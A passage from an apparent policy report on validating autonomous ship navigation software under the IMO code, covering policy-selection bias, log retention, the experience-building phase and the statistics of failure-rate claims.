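The person signing should also ask how many policies the developer trained before choosing one. If ten policies each fail in 2 per cent of encounters, each should fail about six times in 300 tests. There is about an 80 per cent chance that the best-scoring one will, by luck alone, fail three times or fewer, making its measured failure rate half the true rate or less. The developer should test the chosen policy again on encounters that were not used to choose it.

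### Keeping the evidence after approval

The code's 30-day minimum for keeping logs suits accident investigation better than long-term assessment. A ship with 20 encounters a day has 600 in 30 days. Even if none involved a failure, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.5 per cent. The full logs may also be gone before another crew's complaint reaches the company. The owner should therefore keep a short, permanent record of every encounter, with its type, the closest distance, the time of the manoeuvre, the software version and any intervention. Every autonomous ship should also carry the voyage data recorder that SOLAS requires.

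Governments intend to pool such experience in the experience-building phase. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), the phase is meant to collect and analyse data on the use of the code to find where it needs changes. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed in May 2026 to establish the phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how the phase would work. The committee invited proposals for its next session, which is announced in IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026). As of 5 December, governments have not agreed a framework.

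The working group's draft tasks for that session include a reporting template and specifications for a shared data repository. Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry association One Sea wants standardised data and strict deadlines. Some delegations warned against making the phase too burdensome or overlooking the limited capacity of developing maritime nations. Several also thought it unrealistic for the mandatory code to take effect in 2032 and suggested 2036. The working group agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adopting the code, which it may revisit.

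The template should have fields for encounters, hours and miles as well as accidents, with the software version recorded for each. Fifty ships with 20 encounters a day would produce 365,000 encounters in a year. If all of these were free of failures, independent and handled by the same software, they would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 120,000. If the ships were divided equally among ten software versions, each would have only 36,500 encounters, enough to support a claim of below about 1 in 12,000.
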